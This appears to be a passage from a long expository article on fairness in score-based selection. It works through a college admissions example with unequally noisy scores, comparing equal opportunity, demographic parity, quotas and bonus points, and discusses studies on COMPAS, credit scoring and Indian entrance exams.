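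When true quality is a matter of degree, as in the college example, one of the two error rates can be equal across groups by coincidence under a single cutoff, but never both. A cutoff of about 1.66, which fills 177 places, gives both groups the same true positive rate, and therefore the same false negative rate. If the cutoff is at or above the bar, every unqualified applicant is below the cutoff and needs good luck to get in. Larger noise makes enough luck more likely, so the noisily measured group has a higher false positive rate. If the cutoff is at or below the bar, every qualified applicant is above the cutoff and only bad luck can keep them out. Larger noise makes that more likely too, so the noisily measured group has a higher false negative rate.

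Using two cutoffs does not solve the problem. The number of qualified people a college admits from a group can be counted in two ways, which gives

selection rate × success rate = share qualified × true positive rate

Both groups have the same share of qualified applicants, so if they matched on any two of selection rate, true positive rate and success rate, they would also match on the third. But by Lu and Smits's theorem, the precisely measured group has the higher success rate when selection rates are equal. The college can therefore equalize only one of the three.

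Two groups with the same false negative and false positive rates would also have the same selection rate, so no pair of cutoffs can equalize both error rates unless the college admits everyone or no one.

Equalizing success rates would move the college away from equal opportunity. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Linn introduced this criterion in 1973 without advocating it. In the example, the college would admit about 153 people from the precisely measured group and 47 from the noisily measured group, and 60 percent of each would be qualified. The true positive rates would be 92 and 28 percent, further apart than under the expected-quality rule. Under equal opportunity, 91 percent of those admitted from the precisely measured group are qualified, compared with 42 percent from the noisily measured group. Whether that gap is unfair is an ethical question.

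Hardt and colleagues showed that a selector can equalize both kinds of error by adding chance. For instance, the college could set two cutoffs for one group, admit everyone above the higher one and draw lots among those in between. They describe what is possible using each group's ROC curve, which plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cutoff. Where one group's curve lies below the other's, the selector can meet equalized odds only by bringing the better-measured group down to the lower curve.

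In the college example, this would mean admitting 100 people from each group and using lotteries. The college would admit only 47 of the 100 qualified applicants in the precisely measured group, compared with 78 under demographic parity. Qualified applicants in the noisily measured group would do no better than under demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in such a large loss because it gives the selector a strong reason to improve its scores for the group it measures worst, but a college that cannot improve them would only lose good students.

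A lottery can equalize both error rates even when the groups have different shares of qualified applicants, so *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* goes too far when it states that no admissions rule can. The theorem usually cited for this claim, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, is about calibrated scores, meaning that in every group, the fraction of people with a given score who turn out to be qualified equals that score.

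*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reviews how the theorem arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labeled high risk. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated. When the groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect predictor can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates.

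In the college example, exactly 10 percent of each group is qualified, so the theorem's condition that base rates differ is not met. The conflict there comes entirely from the difference in accuracy. A selector who hears that fairness criteria clash "when base rates differ" could wrongly conclude that they never clash when groups are equally qualified.

### When the groups differ but the test does not

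Error rates can also differ when the test is equally accurate for everyone but true quality is distributed differently in the two groups. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) studied this case in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same true quality have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. This rules out differences in bias and in noise, so the college's scores do not have it. Selection invariance means that a selection procedure has the same error rates in every group. It covers true positive rates, false positive rates, the success rate of selected candidates and the share of rejected candidates who are unqualified.

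Borsboom and colleagues proved that measurement invariance generally does not guarantee selection invariance. If two groups have the same spread but one has a higher average, the same test with the same cutoff gives the higher-average group a higher true positive rate and a higher success rate. In the lower-average group, unqualified candidates are more likely to be rejected, and a larger share of the rejected candidates are unqualified.

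The reason, as with good papers from a new research program, is that more of the lower group's qualified members are only just good enough. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with a bar and a cutoff both set at 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone in the example is qualified, with a true quality of either 1 or 2. In either group, a person at 1 has a 16 percent chance of being wrongly rejected, and a person at 2 has a 2 percent chance. But 80 percent of the lower group are at 1, compared with 20 percent of the higher group. The test therefore wrongly rejects 13 percent of the lower group and 5 percent of the higher group, even though equally able people have the same chance of rejection. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined.

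*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected part of the 2008 paper. The result for groups with equal spread stands, but some of the inequalities for groups with different spreads were backward. The 2008 paper had also set the bar at zero, supposedly for convenience. This hid that the direction of the difference depends on how far each group's average is from the bar, measured in that group's own standard deviations. For example, if two groups have the same average and the bar is above it, the group with more varied true quality has the higher true positive rate and success rate.

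Heesen and Romeijn also proved a more general version, which requires only that a person's chance of passing rises with true quality and is the same in both groups at each level of quality. It covers a broad family of distributions that includes the normal, uniform and exponential. True positive rates can be equal in one special case, when the upper tail of the distribution is exponential. Quality is then distributed in the same way among the qualified members of both groups, however far apart the group averages are.

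Two versions of the college example show how the causes differ. In both, the college fills 200 places with a single cutoff, and the bar is 1.28. In the first version, only the noise differs between the groups, as before. In the second, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but true quality averages 0 in one group and −0.5 in the other.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Success rate of the selected |
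|---|---|---|---|
| Only noise differs: precisely measured group | 60% | 0.8% | 89% |
| Only noise differs: noisily measured group | 56% | 8.5% | 42% |
| Only averages differ: higher-average group | 56% | 8.3% | 43% |
| Only averages differ: lower-average group | 53% | 5.2% | 28% |

An auditor who looked only at the gaps in true positive rates, which are four points and three, could hardly tell the two colleges apart. The false positive rates do distinguish them, because unqualified applicants are more likely to get in if they belong to the noisily measured group and less likely if they belong to the lower-average group. Success rates don't help tell the causes apart, because the group with the lower true positive rate also has the lower success rate in both colleges.

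The same distinction matters for an older standard of test fairness, proposed by the psychologist T. Anne Cleary in 1968. Under her standard, a test is biased if a single prediction line consistently predicts too high or too low for one group. Studies often find that such a line predicts better results for lower-scoring minority groups than they achieve, and some researchers have concluded that the tests favor those groups. Borsboom and colleagues point out that an equally accurate test would produce this pattern whenever the groups' averages differ, because under Kelley's formula the best guess at a given score is lower for someone from the lower-average group. A test can therefore measure both groups equally well and still fail Cleary's standard.

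Both causes can be present at once, and error rates alone may not reveal what caused a gap. Hardt and colleagues constructed two examples that are identical in every statistic involving outcomes, group membership and scores. In one, the best predictive score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses something like wealth, which directly affects whether the applicant repays a loan. Many people would judge the two cases differently, but any fairness test based only on those statistics, including equal opportunity, must give the same result for both.

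## How much does equal opportunity cost, and who pays?

In the college example, equal opportunity lowers the average true quality of admitted students by about 8 percent compared with the expected-quality rule. Demographic parity lowers it by about 2 percent. Equal opportunity has a much larger effect because it moves about twice as many places between the groups, and each extra place moved lowers quality by more than the one before.

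### What each place costs

Suppose the college takes one place from the precisely measured group and gives it to the noisily measured group. It loses the lowest-scoring applicant it had admitted from the first group and gains the highest-scoring applicant it had rejected from the second. With 200 places, the average quality of the class changes by

(expected quality of the applicant gained − expected quality of the applicant lost) ÷ 200

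Under the expected-quality rule, these two applicants are almost equally good, at about 1.06, so the first move barely lowers the average. Each further move selects an applicant lower on the noisily measured group's list and gives up a better applicant from the other group, so the gap between the two widens. The average is therefore a concave function of the number of places the noisily measured group gets. Its graph is nearly flat at the top and steeper further away, as Emelianov and colleagues proved for normal distributions.

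| Rule | Places, precisely and noisily measured | Expected quality of the last applicant admitted from each | Average true quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 133 and 67 | 1.06 and 1.06 | 1.48 | none |
| Demographic parity | 100 and 100 | 1.22 and 0.91 | 1.45 | 2% |
| Raw score | 67 and 133 | 1.42 and 0.79 | 1.38 | 7% |
| Equal opportunity | 63 and 137 | 1.45 and 0.77 | 1.36 | 8% |

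Parity is 33 places away from the best split and lowers the average by 0.025. The raw-score split is twice as far from the best split and lowers the average four times as much, by 0.10.

The averages come from a standard formula. If a college admits the top share x of a group, and z is the number of standard deviations above the average where that share begins, then

average true quality of those admitted = √reliability × φ(z) ÷ x

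Under equal opportunity, this gives an average of 1.86 for the 63 people from the precisely measured group, 1.13 for the 137 from the noisily measured group, and 1.36 for the whole class.

The percentage loss depends on the scale used for quality. Here quality is the distance above the average applicant, so a class chosen by lottery would average 0, and the college gives up 8 percent of the benefit of using scores instead of a lottery. On a scale where applicants average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the same change is a drop from 64.8 to 63.6, or less than 2 percent. The drop is 0.12 standard deviations on both scales.

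The cost of equal opportunity also depends on which rule it replaces. A college that now uses raw scores would lose only about 1 percent by switching to equal opportunity, and would gain by switching to parity instead.

### How the cost varies

In the next table, the reliability of the noisily measured group's scores and the number of places vary. The reliability of the other group's scores stays at 0.9, and the top 10 percent of each group still count as qualified.

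| Reliability, noisily measured group | Places | Average under the best rule | Average under equal opportunity | Cost of parity | Cost of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 200 | 1.57 | 1.54 | under 1% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1.48 | 1.36 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 6% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.76 | 1.63 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 1.17 | 1.05 | under 1% | 10% |

How much student quality the college gives up under equal opportunity depends mostly on the gap in reliability between the groups' scores. When the gap is small, the loss is small because the best rule is already fairly close to equal opportunity. When the gap is large, the college would admit few people from the noisily measured group under the best rule but many under equal opportunity, so the loss is large.

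The number of places has less effect. Equal opportunity lowers the average by about 0.12 standard deviations in all three rows with a reliability of 0.5. As a percentage of the average, this loss rises with the number of places only because a less selective college has a lower average to begin with.

Equal opportunity costs less when the group with noisier scores is smaller, but the cost doesn't fall in proportion to the group's size. If that group makes up a fifth of the applicants instead of half, the cost is still between 6 and 7 percent.

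### Counting qualified students instead

A college that wants as many qualified students as possible would compare equal opportunity with the probability rule, which selects 126 of the 200 qualified applicants. The expected-quality rule and parity each select 125, one fewer. Equal opportunity selects 114, about 9 percent fewer than the probability rule.

The two ways of measuring the cost agree here, but they can differ a lot when the bar is somewhere else. With 200 places throughout, the results are:

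| Share of applicants who are qualified | Qualified applicants found, probability rule and equal opportunity | Cost in qualified applicants | Cost in average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 and 195 | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 126 and 114 | 9% | 8% |
| 1% | 18.7 and 18.1 | 3% | 21% |

In the last row, the probability rule already gives most places to the group with the noisiest scores. Equal opportunity gives that group slightly more and loses less than one of the 20 qualified applicants. But a college that cares about the average student would lose a lot under the same policy, because 177 of its 200 places go to the group whose scores are least informative.

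### The most that parity can cost

Emelianov and colleagues derived a limit on what parity can cost a selector who would otherwise use the expected-quality rule. It applies when the groups are equally good, true quality and noise are normally distributed, average quality is not negative, and the selector takes no more than half of the candidates:

average under the best rule ÷ average under parity ≤ 1 + p(v − 1) ÷ (p + (1 − p)v)

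Here p is the noisily measured group's share of the candidates, and v is the standard deviation of its scores divided by that of the other group's scores. In the college example, p is 0.5 and v is 1.34, so the best rule's average can be at most 15 percent higher than parity's. A more exact limit, which accounts for the number of places, is 11 percent for 200 places. The actual difference is under 2 percent.

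The limit is loose for a college like this one but accurate when places are very scarce. Nearly all of the most promising candidates then come from the precisely measured group, while parity still gives the other group its full share. If the noise also grows indefinitely, the right-hand side approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). The best rule's average can then be up to twice parity's if the groups are equal in size, but at most 25 percent higher if the noisily measured group makes up a fifth of the candidates.

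Equal opportunity can lower average quality by more than this. When only 1 percent of applicants are qualified, the best rule's average is 26 percent higher than equal opportunity's, well above the 15 percent limit for parity. The loss under equal opportunity has no comparable limit. If one group's scores were pure noise and the bar were extremely high, equal opportunity would in effect fill nearly every place at random from that group, and average quality would fall almost to that of a random applicant.

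*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) gives a worst case for a variant it calls achievable equal opportunity. With m groups, the requirement can reduce the number of qualified people found by a factor of up to m, so two groups can mean a loss of up to half. In the example that comes closest to this limit, the groups are equally large, but qualified people are far more common in one of them. The unconstrained selector uses all its capacity on that group, while the fair selector has to spread it evenly across groups. The loss in this example comes from the difference in how many people are qualified, not from unequal noise.

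### Measured costs

The best-known figures come from a study of credit scores by Hardt and colleagues. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. Their imaginary lender profits from a group of borrowers only if at least 82 percent of them do not default. They then calculated how much of the maximum profit the lender would keep under each rule:

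| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs that maximize profit | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

In the credit data, equal opportunity costs about 7 percent, close to the figure in the college example, but parity costs 30 percent, compared with 2 percent for the college. The main reason is that the college's two groups are equally good, whereas the racial groups in the credit data differed in their default rates as well as in how accurately the scores predicted default. Parity therefore required the lender to make many loans that lost money. A selector can't tell which rule will cost less without knowing whether the groups differ in quality, in score accuracy or in both.

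These profits come from a model, not a lender's accounts. Hardt and colleagues also chose a broad definition of default because it better illustrated the differences between the rules. By their estimate, an 18 percent chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2 percent chance of default on a particular new loan. The evidence is limited, but the study does report the profit kept under each rule, so *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) is too harsh in stating that the study did not examine the trade-off between profit and fairness.

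Later studies have found smaller losses of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined several public programs that could help only a limited number of people. They measured accuracy as the share of people on the final list who really needed help, and found that making the list fairer reduced this share by a negligible amount. This held across policy areas, over time, and for different list lengths and group sizes. They point out that when the length of the list is fixed, this share also determines what proportion of all people in need the program reaches, so that proportion also falls very little.

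*Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) studies how an online platform delivers advertisements. In all four of its scenarios, equal opportunity reduced the platform's utility the most of any fairness rule, but by at most a couple of percentage points. Equal exposure for the groups reduced utility less, as parity does in the college example.

Small losses like these are consistent with the larger ones. Small departures from a selector's best rule lose very little, so a selector whose best rule already treats the groups similarly can equalize their chances with little loss. The results from public programs are encouraging for programs of that kind, but a college can't use them to estimate what it would lose if its scores had a reliability of 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other.

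### Why weaker information creates a cost

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the cost of equal opportunity to scores that separate qualified from unqualified people less well in one group. In their example, half of each group is qualified, and exam scores have a standard deviation of 1 among both qualified and unqualified people. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the first group but 1 in the second, so qualified and unqualified people are harder to tell apart in the second group.

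The most accurate cutoff in each group is halfway between the two averages, at 2 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. These cutoffs wrongly reject 2.3 percent of the qualified people in the first group and 6.7 percent in the second. A selector could equalize these rates by moving either group's cutoff, but decisions about that group would become less accurate. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 2 would increase the share of its unqualified members who are wrongly accepted from 6.7 to 16 percent. Raising the first group's cutoff to 2.5 would mean rejecting more of its qualified members.

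Dutta and colleagues generalize this using Chernoff information, which measures how well scores separate qualified people from unqualified people. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages a distance d apart, it is d² ÷ 8, or 2 for the first group and 1.125 for the second. A higher value means the best cutoff makes fewer mistakes. Using this approximation, they proved that if the two groups have the same value, each group's most accurate cutoff already satisfies equal opportunity. If the values differ, any pair of cutoffs that satisfies equal opportunity gives at least one group a cutoff that is less accurate than its best one. New information about a group raises the group's Chernoff information only if it reveals something about who is qualified that the existing scores do not.

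They also argue that there is, in a sense, no trade-off. For any such pair of groups, they can construct ideal scores for which the fair cutoff is also the most accurate. In the example, the unqualified members of the second group would average 0 instead of 1, making 2 the most accurate cutoff for both groups. They conclude that selectors should judge accuracy against such ideal data. But the theorem shows only that these scores are mathematically possible, and a selector who lowers the cutoff on the actual scores will still accept more unqualified people. The argument is stronger where there is separate evidence that the recorded scores or outcomes are biased.

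Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) ask in *Algorithm Design* which combinations of accuracy and fairness are possible with a given set of information. They call one outcome more accurate than another if both groups' error rates are lower, and fairer if the gap between those rates is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of outcomes that a selector could not improve in both respects at once.

The shape of the frontier depends on whether one group always has the lower error rate. Suppose a pass-fail test is right for three-quarters of one group and two-thirds of the other. Following the test is the best policy for both groups, but it leaves error rates of 25 and 33 percent. Liang and colleagues call such information group-skewed and give unequally accurate measurement as one likely cause. If the selector can't use group membership, the only way to equalize these error rates is to ignore the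 test and be wrong half the time for everyone. Some people might accept a loss to both groups for the sake of equality. Liang and colleagues mention an experiment in which 31 percent of subjects made such choices.

If the selector can use group membership, the worse-measured group doesn't have to lose anything. The selector follows the test for everyone in that group and tosses a coin for a third of the cases in the better-measured group, which raises the better-measured group's error rate to 33 percent. Every point on the frontier then gives the worse-measured group its lowest possible error rate, and the error rates become more equal only because decisions about the better-measured group get worse.

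This bleak result for fairness comes from a model in which the selector can accept any number of people, so rejecting someone from one group does not help the other. The college has a limited number of places, so each place that one group loses goes to the other, and equal opportunity helps the qualified members of the group with noisier scores.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. Suppose the college counts both the qualified applicants it rejects and the unqualified ones it admits as errors. Moving from the expected-quality rule to equal opportunity then lowers errors in the precisely measured group from 57 to 49 but raises them in the noisily measured group from 93 to 123, which widens the gap between the groups.

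### Is the cost partly an illusion?

The measured loss of accuracy from a fairness rule can be misleading if the outcome used to measure it is biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make this argument about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Such programs learn from records of who was arrested again, but courts want to know who will commit another crime. The paper cites evidence that police arrest Black people more readily than White people. For example, Black people account for 29 percent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. So a fairness rule that makes a program worse at predicting arrests may not make it worse at predicting crime.

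One study trained an ordinary statistical model on the COMPAS data, then adjusted it to label Black and other defendants high risk at nearly the same rate. Accuracy in predicting new arrests fell by 31 percent for Black defendants and by 5 percent for the rest. The study's counts of the two kinds of error are hard to interpret because it defines a false positive as a low-risk person labeled high risk but seems to use the opposite meaning in its results. Under either meaning, the total number of errors rose from 321 to 424.

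Their case that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly therefore depends entirely on the bias in arrests. That bias is well documented, but they acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who actually commits crimes, so they can't show that the adjusted model predicts crime better. Labeling both groups high risk at the same rate would exactly correct the bias only if both groups reoffended equally often. They tested demographic parity and equalized odds but not equal opportunity, though they expect similar results for other fairness rules.

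The argument does not apply to noise. In the college example, the loss of 0.12 standard deviations is in true quality, not in a biased record of it. Suppose the college estimated this loss from students' later grades, which were a noisy but unbiased measure of true quality. If the errors in the grades were unrelated to the errors in the admission scores, they would average out, and the estimate would still be about 0.12.

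A real selector, however, may have both noisy scores and a biased outcome measure. If the college's graders marked students from the noisily measured group down by 0.3, equal opportunity would appear to cost 0.22 instead of 0.12, because it admits more of the students who are marked down. So a selector should check the outcome measure for bias before accepting an estimate of the cost, but correcting the bias would not remove the part of the cost that comes from noise.

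Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite research showing that several models can often predict equally well, so a selector may be able to choose a fairer one without losing accuracy. This helps a selector whose current model ignores useful information, but not a college that already uses the expected-quality rule, since any other split of places lowers the average expected quality of its admits.

### Who pays

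The college's own loss is an average that is 0.12 standard deviations lower and a class with 11 fewer qualified students than under the expected-quality rule. Applicants gain and lose much more than these totals suggest:

| Applicants admitted | Expected-quality rule | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, precisely measured group | 88 | 57 |
| Qualified, noisily measured group | 37 | 57 |
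| Unqualified, precisely measured group | 45 | 6 |
| Unqualified, noisily measured group | 30 | 80 |

Compared with the expected-quality rule, equal opportunity admits 31 fewer qualified people from the precisely measured group and 20 more from the noisily measured group. Most of those who lose places are only just qualified. In the precisely measured group, an applicant with a true quality of 1.3 has a 65 percent chance of admission under the expected-quality rule and a 17 percent chance under equal opportunity. For an applicant with a true quality of 2, the chance falls only from 99 to 88 percent.

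Cole argues, as do Hardt and colleagues, that the institution should bear the burden of poor predictions. Their argument is more convincing for lending than for admissions. A lender can approve more borrowers without turning others away, though it may still raise the cutoff for the best-measured group, because the most profitable way to equalize true positive rates is usually to choose a rate between the groups' original rates. A college with a fixed number of places has to reject someone for each extra person it admits. Much of the burden then falls on the rejected applicants, who had no part in the college's choice of scoring method.

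When the number of loans isn't fixed, a fairness adjustment can increase approvals for one group without reducing the total for others. In an earlier mortgage study that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe, an adjustment that nearly equalized approval rates raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants also rose by 6 percent. The lender bears the risk of the extra loans. The study can't show how large that risk is because its model was trained on lenders' past decisions, not on whether borrowers repaid.

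Equal opportunity can also hurt people who are selected and then fail. The college admits 80 unqualified applicants from the noisily measured group under equal opportunity, and 30 under the expected-quality rule. If "qualified" means able to finish the degree, 50 more people from that group may spend time and money on a course they don't complete, although 39 fewer from the other group will. If it means likely to finish near the top of the class, most of the 80 may do well and be glad they got in. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equal opportunity makes it easier for minority borrowers who will default to get loans. They treat this as the lender's problem, but borrowers who can't repay are worse off too.

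## What do quotas, bonus points and adjusted scores achieve?

A college that wants a different balance between its two groups can reserve places, add points, multiply scores, or compare applicants only with others in their own group. None of these remedies changes the order of applicants within a group, so the college still admits people from the top of each group's list. Each remedy is therefore equivalent to setting a separate cutoff for each group, and two remedies that give each group the same number of places admit exactly the same people.

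The table shows the results of some common remedies at the college with 200 places. As before, reliability is 0.9 for the precisely measured group and 0.5 for the other, and the top 10 percent of each group count as qualified. Each pair of numbers lists the precisely measured group first.

| Remedy | Places | True positive rates | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no remedy | 67 and 133 | 60% and 56% | 1.38 |
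| Raw scores with a four-fifths rule | 89 and 111 | 73% and 51% | 1.43 |
| Standardized scores or ranks within each group | 100 and 100 | 78% and 47% | 1.45 |
| Expected quality with a four-fifths rule | 111 and 89 | 82% and 44% | 1.47 |
| Expected quality, no remedy | 133 and 67 | 88% and 37% | 1.48 |
| Raw scores with a 0.06 bonus for the noisily measured group | 63 and 137 | 57% and 57% | 1.36 |

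Only the last row satisfies equal opportunity, because the size of its bonus comes from the earlier search for two cutoffs. A quota of exactly 137 places for the noisily measured group would have the same effect. The ready-made formulas in the other rows serve other goals.

### Adding points and multiplying scores

The bonus in the last row is tiny because raw scores already come close to equal opportunity with this bar and this number of places. If the college had only 100 places, it would instead have to deduct about 0.25 points from the scores of the noisily measured group. A college that kept the same bonus as its class size changed could end up favoring the wrong group.

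The size of the bonus also depends on which score the college adds it to. Ranking applicants by expected quality already pulls the noisily measured group's high scores a long way toward the average, so the college then needs a bonus of 0.68 to reach the same 137 places.

When the applicants change, a bonus lets the split of places between groups change too, while a quota keeps it fixed. Suppose the noisily measured group's average rises by 0.2 one year. With the same bonus of 0.06 on raw scores, the group would get about 150 places instead of the 137 set by a fixed quota.

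Multiplying scores can produce any of the same splits. Both groups average 0 in the college example, which makes the pattern easy to see:

| Multiply each group's scores by | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | Raw-score rule |
| √reliability | 0.95 and 0.71 | Demographic parity |
| Reliability | 0.9 and 0.5 | Expected-quality rule |

The middle row is the same as standardizing, because in this example the standard deviation of a group's scores is 1 ÷ √reliability. Standardizing shrinks unreliable scores, but less than Kelley's formula does. To reach equal opportunity, the college would instead have to stretch the noisily measured group's scores slightly, multiplying them by about 1.04. Shrinking them is sensible for a college that wants the best class, but here it takes the college further from equal opportunity.

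### Comparing applicants with their own group

To standardize a score, the college subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. A raw score of 2 becomes 1.90 in the precisely measured group and 1.41 in the noisily measured group. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, a single cutoff on the standardized scores selects the same share of each group. A single cutoff on applicants' percentile ranks within their group selects equal shares even if the shapes differ.

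Both methods remove bias even when the college doesn't know how large it is. If the readers mark everyone in one group down by 0.3, neither the standardized scores nor the ranks within that group change. But a real difference in average quality disappears in the same way, so a group gets no more places for having better applicants on average. The college has to believe that the groups are equally good, or decide to treat them as if they were.

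In *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017) define a candidate's quality as their rank within their own population. Their example is a university department hiring in several subfields, where citation counts and styles of reference letter differ too much to compare. A candidate who is better than 95 percent of one subfield counts as equal to a candidate who is better than 95 percent of another.

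However, the department sees only this year's applicants, and the best of them might be mediocre by the standards of a typical year. The simplest response is to take the applicants who rank highest within their own subfield. When each subfield has the same number of applicants, this is fair in the weak sense that, before anyone knows who else will apply, a better candidate never has a lower chance of selection than a worse one.

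Kearns and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which nobody in the actual pool may have a higher chance of being chosen than someone who is truly better. They prove that this standard forces the department to choose almost at random. Either of two people with similar ranks in different subfields might truly be the better one, so the department must give them equal chances. Each must also have the same chance as others with similar ranks in the other subfield, and so the requirement of equal chances extends to most of the pool.

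One solution is to let a worse candidate have a slightly higher chance of selection than a better one. The algorithm turns ranks into scores, adds random noise and picks the highest results. The loss in quality shrinks toward zero as the pools grow, but it can be large in small pools. In a simulation with 15 places and populations of 100 and 50, no candidate's chance was more than 1.56 times that of a better candidate, but those selected ranked about 20 percentile points lower on average than the best possible selection.

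The uncertainty in this model is about how strong a year's applicants are. Its scores put candidates from the same population in the right order, unlike the college's scores. If the college compared candidates by their rank within their own population, it would achieve demographic parity but not equal opportunity.

### When a quota raises average quality

The best-known minimum ratio is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's, the guidelines treat the procedure as having an adverse impact, and the employer must justify using it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the guidelines' reading of the law unconstitutional. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its part of the guidelines.

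Emelianov and colleagues treat the ratio as a method of selection and generalize it to a "gamma-rule," under which each group's selection rate must be at least γ times the other's. With γ = 0.8 this is the four-fifths rule, with γ = 1 it is demographic parity, and with γ = 0 it requires nothing. The rule guarantees each group a minimum number of places:

minimum = places × γ × group's size ÷ (other group's size + γ × group's size)

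For the college, with γ = 0.8, this is 200 × 800 ÷ 1,800, or 89 places. The college fills each group's minimum from the top of that group's list, then gives the other places to the best remaining applicants.

A quota can raise the quality of the class. Emelianov and colleagues proved that demographic parity strictly raises average quality for a selector who uses raw scores, if the groups are equally good, the scores are unbiased, and quality and noise are normally distributed. This holds whatever share of candidates the selector takes, except at exactly half, where demographic parity and raw-score selection pick the same people. Requiring a weaker ratio never lowers quality, but it may have no effect. For instance, the college's raw-score rule already gives a ratio of about 0.5, so a gamma-rule with γ = 0.5 would change almost nothing.

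A quota can improve on selection by raw scores because raw scores give the precisely measured group only 67 places, while the best split gives it 133. A quota that raises the number to 89 or 100 brings the college closer to that split. The expected-quality rule already produces the best split, so any quota that changes its result lowers average quality, though by no more than the limit given earlier. In the college example, adding a four-fifths rule lowers the average from 1.48 to 1.47.

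When a college selects on raw scores and admits a small share of applicants, the quota shifts places from the noisily measured group to the precisely measured one. If the noisily measured group is the disadvantaged one, a quota meant to help it will have no effect or the opposite effect.

The quota also takes the raw-score college further from equal opportunity, widening the gap in true positive rates from 4 points to 22. Equal opportunity would break the four-fifths rule here, because the ratio between the two groups' selection rates would be 0.46. That ratio would be 0.13 if 1 percent of all applicants were qualified, and 0.94 if half were, which would make the two requirements compatible.

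Emelianov and colleagues describe an earlier result about quotas, by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which assumes that selectors are biased. It concerns the Rooney rule, which began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. If selectors underrate that group badly enough, the rule raises the quality of the people they interview. The quota in this case helps a group that the selector undervalued, whereas unequal noise can make a selector overvalue a group even without prejudice in its favor.

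Parity can lower average quality when scores are biased as well as noisy. The same researchers later proved that this happens at some class sizes if a selector using raw scores underrates or overrates one group, or if the groups' averages differ. Suppose the college has 600 places and its readers mark the noisily measured group down by 0.3. Noise alone would give that group too many places, but bias takes some of them away. Raw scores then split the places 316 to 284, close to the best split of 327 to 273. Parity changes the split to 300 and 300, which is further from the best, but average quality drops by only about 0.002.

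Emelianov and colleagues also studied selection in two stages, in which an employer makes a shortlist from noisy scores and then learns the true quality of everyone on it. Parity in the shortlist improves the final selection if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of jobs, or if it includes a large share of the candidates. For shortlists of intermediate length, parity can make the final selection worse, but by much less than it improves it at other lengths. A likely reason is that the employer can still drop shortlisted candidates who turn out to be weak, so an uncertain candidate is worth more on a shortlist than in a final selection, and giving the noisily measured group extra places there is less of a mistake.

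### A test with entrance exam results

The same researchers tested these rules on results from the 2009 joint entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes, which 384,977 candidates took, about a quarter of them women. They treated each candidate's actual grade as true quality, then added artificial noise to produce the score a selector would see. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 for men and 10, 40, 70 or 100 for women. Grades were far from normally distributed, and men had both a higher average than women (30.8 compared with 21.2) and a wider spread (a standard deviation of 51.8 compared with 39.3).

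When women's scores were much noisier than men's, parity raised average quality compared with selecting on raw scores, by up to about 20 percent if the selector took a small share of candidates and by up to 5 percent if it took a large share. When the noise was similar, parity made no difference for large selections but lowered average quality by about 2 percent for small ones, because more men than women had very high grades.

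The experiment is evidence that the theorem does not depend on bell curves or perfectly equal groups. The researchers chose the noise themselves, so the results don't show that the exam measures women less accurately. Some of the noise levels are extreme. Noise of 100 would give women's scores a reliability of about 0.13, compared with 0.96 for men's. At 40, women's reliability is about 0.49, close to the figure in the college example. There, moving from raw scores to parity raises average quality by between 5 and 6 percent, which is probably a better guide to what a selector with fairly inaccurate scores for one group could gain.

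### What no adjustment can change

Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) proved in *Signed Exposure* that all these remedies leave one loss in place. Two of the four authors work at a company, Fleamily, and two at the University of Notre Dame. They study dating platforms on which AI agents contact people on a user's behalf. The platform wants to contact people who will welcome this, but it has only a noisy estimate of each person's willingness. The mathematics is the same as for the college, with willingness in place of true quality.

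If a selector transforms everyone's scores in the same way, and in a way that keeps them in the same order, the same people get in. A college that takes logarithms of all its scores, rescales them from 0 to 100 or grades everyone on the same curve doesn't change the order of its applicants, so the top 200 are the same people. A transformation can change who gets in only if it treats the groups differently.

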